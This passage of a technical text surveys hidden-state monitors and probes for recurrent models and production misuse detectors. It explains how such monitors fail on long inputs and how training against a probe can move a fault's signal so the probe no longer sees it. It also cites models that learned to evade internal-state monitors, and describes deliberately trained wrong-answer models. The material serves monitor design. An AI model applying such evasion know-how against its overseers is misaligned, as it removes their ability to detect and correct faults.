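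An alarm based on the size of the state has a similar weakness in Mamba, since it could flag the repaired model. A limit on input length would be safer until the repair is ready, because the fault appears only beyond the training length and counting tokens requires no access to the hidden state. The limit would reject some texts that the model could have handled, but its behaviour is easy to predict.

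Retraining can also make an alarm obsolete. In the flip-flop network, an operator could watch for the output (−0.84, −0.40), which belongs to a spurious attractor. A new network with different random weights would probably have spurious attractors elsewhere or none. An engineer would still know from the diagnosis what kind of fault to look for, but would have to rebuild the alarm.

For some tasks, the output is easier to check than the hidden state. A Sudoku solver's hidden state may settle on a right or a wrong grid, so an alarm for settled states would flag every puzzle it solved. A short program can instead check the finished grid against the rules and the original clues. A hidden-state monitor is more useful when nobody can check the output in time, or when a problem must be caught before the output is ready.

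### Run-time checks on recurrent states

Some researchers have adapted the grouping of hidden states for use while a network is running. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) aims to detect adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The method projects the hidden states from training onto a few principal components and divides each component into equal intervals. Each resulting cell counts as one state, so three components with five intervals each give 125 states. The method then counts how often the network moves from one state to another to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

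To compare two inputs, the method lists the cells that each one visits and calculates

$$\text{similarity}(x, y) = \frac{|S_x \cap S_y|}{|S_x \cup S_y|}$$

where $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the two sets of cells. If two inputs visit 12 cells each and share 10 of them, their similarity is 10/14, or 0.71. Du and colleagues got a score of 0.71 for recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature". A second measure does the same with moves between cells, and gave 0.64 for this pair.

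The method detected 97 percent of adversarial inputs to image classifiers and 89 percent of those to speech recognisers. These are good results, but their practical value depends on the false-alarm rate and on how often people submit adversarial inputs. If the false-alarm rate were 3 percent and 100 in every million inputs to an image classifier were adversarial, the method would detect about 97 of them and raise about 30,000 false alarms.

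The similarity measure also does not account for how long a run stays in each cell. A run that passes through a cell once has the same entry in the list as a run that stays there for 500 steps, so the measure could miss a state stuck in a familiar cell. A simple remedy is to use the Markov chain to calculate how likely a long stay is. If healthy runs stay in a particular cell with probability 0.5 at each step, a stay of 20 further steps has about a one-in-a-million chance and would justify an alarm. This assumes that the chance of leaving does not depend on how long the state has been there, which would need checking.

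*DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) predicts a network's mistakes directly. It clusters the hidden states, then trains a model based on decision trees to estimate, from the clusters a run visits and the moves between them, the probability that the network's answer is wrong. On handwritten digits and eight spoken commands, such as "left" and "stop", the predictions had an AUC above 0.80, where 0.5 is chance.

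Whether an AUC of 0.80 is enough depends on what happens after an alarm. The paper gives voice control of an electric wheelchair as an example where mistakes would be serious. Suppose the chair mishears 100 commands in 10,000. With an AUC of 0.80, an average of 1,980 of the 9,900 correct commands would rank as more doubtful than a mistake. Stopping the chair that often would be intolerable, but asking the user to repeat some of the most doubtful commands might be acceptable.

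### Methods carried over from transformers

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested several interpretability tools built for transformers on the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV, and most of them worked. One tool, the tuned lens, trains a small linear map at each layer to read out the model's provisional prediction of the next token. These predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

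Paulo and colleagues' most relevant experiment for monitoring used models that they had deliberately trained to give wrong answers. Each model answered correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors if it contained "Bob". They trained linear probes to read the correct answer from the model's activations on Alice prompts. The same probes also found the correct answer on Bob prompts, even though the model's output was wrong. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when a probe's answer disagreed with the model's. However, the fault was artificial, and if a model was wrong because it had never learned the answer, its activations would not contain the correct answer for a probe to read.

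They also tested an alarm that needs no examples of failure. It collects the probe scores from all layers into a vector $v$ and measures how far $v$ is from its usual range on easy Alice prompts:

$$d = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ describes how the scores normally vary together. If the scores vary independently, this amounts to counting standard deviations. A score that normally varies by 0.1 and is off by 0.3 contributes a distance of 3, while one that normally varies by 10 and is off by 3 contributes only 0.3. A plain norm would mostly reflect the second score and could miss the first.

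A large distance still shows only that the model is in an unusual condition, and unusual prompts can have good answers. A repair can also change what is usual, so the operator would have to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ again after every retraining. These probes read the activations that pass from layer to layer, not the recurrent state that passes from token to token. Monitoring the recurrent state as well would make sense for detecting a fault such as Mamba's drift on long inputs. Paulo and colleagues showed that adding a vector to the recurrent state can at least steer a model's behaviour.

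### Probes in production

By 2026, probes had become a normal part of large commercial systems, where they are used mainly to detect people trying to misuse a model, not to find faults in it. Developers can learn from them how to make a research tool into a reliable alarm, but not how to monitor a recurrent state, because these probes read activations that the model computes for each token.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that protected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange. If the score is high, a separate language model also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic ending January 1, 2026, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal.

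This arrangement deals with the base-rate problem because a false alarm from the probe usually leads to extra computation rather than a refusal. In the earlier example, a second detector with the same accuracy, applied only to the 10,098 flagged sequences, would keep 98 of the real alarms and reduce the false ones from 9,999 to about 100. That calculation assumes the two detectors make independent errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

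Google has also deployed probes in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose an alarm threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

Their main difficulty was length generalisation, which is also a problem for Mamba. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that included large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares four ways to combine token scores into one score for the prompt.

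| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 detectors | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

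The four probes look fairly similar on short prompts, but on long ones two of them miss nearly every attack and another flags most harmless prompts. Arithmetic explains both failures. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +10 each, all other tokens score −1, and an average above 0 triggers the alarm. With 500 other tokens, the average is +0.83. With 900,000, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 that a prompt with no harmful request would score.

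Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a 600-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.06 percent of the time and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59 percent of the time. The probe in the third row is a compromise, since an attack has to produce high scores over several neighbouring tokens. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

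None of these probes is hard to evade. Every method tested, including language models used as classifiers, missed some attacks that used publicly known tricks. Faults in a recurrent network do not normally adapt to the monitor, so detecting them is easier in this respect than detecting attacks.

A probe also needs regular maintenance. As Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, point out, every new model needs its own probe. They trained probes on 20 models to find out whether a developer could predict a probe's performance in advance. They measured the error $E$ as 1 minus the AUC. With a million labelled examples, the error for a model with $N$ billion parameters followed

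$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

For probes that judged whether statements were true in Qwen2.5 models, $A$ was 0.15 and $\alpha$ was 0.22, so doubling the model's size reduced the error by about 14 percent. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. Getting halfway from chance to the lowest achievable error took 8,200 labels in the smallest model and 240 in the largest. Laws fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases.

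This makes planning easier, but the errors are still large for a stand-alone alarm. The largest Qwen2.5 model had an error of 0.056, so a false statement would on average rank below 5.6 percent of true ones. The test was deliberately difficult, using pairs of statements that differed only in the answer, so ordinary traffic may be easier.

### Does a black-box probe count as interpretability?

Some researchers reserve the word "interpretability" for methods that depend on a person understanding the model's internal computation. Under this definition, a probe that only produces a score is an ordinary classifier that takes activations as its input. Others use the word more broadly. Kramár and colleagues list it among their paper's keywords and note that probes began as a diagnostic technique.

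A practical argument for the narrower definition is that if people can recognise a problem from a model's outputs and collect labelled examples, standard machine learning will usually handle it well, and understanding the internals adds little. Wu and Wei's work fits this view because their laws predict how well a probe will perform without explaining how the model represents a false statement or a harmful request.

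*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes that predict hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probes did. The probes were still useful when an operator needed a warning before the model had produced any text.

The paper also reports that steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, did not correct the errors in any of the seven models. A probe can detect a fault through a side effect, as a thermometer detects illness through fever, and changing the side effect need not remove the cause. The activations may still have had a causal role, because the added vector may have been too crude or may have pushed the model into states it never normally reaches. But the result shows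 that an engineer cannot assume that a successful detector has found something to repair.

Understanding a model is more useful when its outputs do not reveal the fault, as when the exit gate collapsed in some looped models. An engineer who knew the gate's purpose could set an alarm on its probabilities without any examples of failure.

The evidence people expect from a probe matters more than whether they call it an explanation. A probe in a deployed system should have to pass the same tests as any other classifier, including tests on long inputs and at realistic failure rates. Calling it an explanation should not make people trust it more, but there is a real risk that it will, because participants in Kaur and colleagues' study readily accepted charts they did not understand. An engineer who uses the probe's score to argue that part of the hidden state causes a failure still needs to test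 that claim with an intervention.

### Training against a tool

Once a tool can detect a fault, it is tempting to train the model until the tool stops detecting it. If $s(h)$ is the tool's score for a hidden state, the new training objective would be

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, s(h)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises a high score. Training can lower the score by removing the fault. It can also lower the score by changing how the state represents the fault, so that the tool no longer detects it.

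The state-space update makes the second possibility easy to see. Divide every $B_t$ by 10 and multiply every $C_t$ by 10:

$$h'_t = A_t h'_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{10}B_t x_t, \qquad y'_t = (10\,C_t)^{\top} h'_t$$

When the hidden state starts at zero, $h'_t$ is always one-tenth of $h_t$, so $y'_t$ equals $y_t$ exactly. The layer makes the same errors as before, but an alarm with a fixed threshold on the hidden state's norm is ten times less sensitive.

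A linear probe is vulnerable in the same way. In a Mamba-2 head, where $A_t$ is a single number, replacing $B_t$ with $QB_t$ and $C_t$ with $(Q^{-1})^{\top}C_t$ turns the state into $Qh_t$ and leaves the output unchanged, for any invertible matrix $Q$. Suppose the probe reads the first component of the state, which is large in faulty runs. If $Q$ swaps the first two components, the information about the fault moves to the second, and the probe reads something unrelated. This change doesn't affect $A_t$, which sets how fast old content fades, so a tool that measured $A_t$ would still work, although training might produce a different change that defeats it.

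These examples prove that a lower score need not mean a better model. Whether training will lower the score through deception is a separate question, but there is some evidence that it can. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned through reinforcement learning to evade certain monitors of their internal states.

Some training on internal quantities is sensible, such as *Parcae*'s limit on how much of the old state carries over, or the penalty that spreads out an exit gate's choices. In both cases the engineers wanted to control the internal quantity itself. A probe's score is usually only a sign of what they want to control, so it is a much riskier training target. Even with the exit gate, once training has rewarded a healthy spread of probabilities, that spread is weaker evidence that the model makes good use of its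 loops.

An engineer who has trained against a probe should train a new probe on the retrained model, using fresh examples labelled by that model's outputs. If the new probe detects the fault but the old one no longer does, training has moved the signal without removing it. If neither probe detects the fault, it may be gone, or its representation may have become too complicated for a simple probe, so the engineer still has to test the model's behaviour.

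Choosing among repairs can cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a team tries 50 useless repairs, and a hidden-state check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing each one. If these errors are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one useless repair passes. The team should confirm the chosen repair with a test that was not used in the selection, such as perplexity on previously unused long texts.
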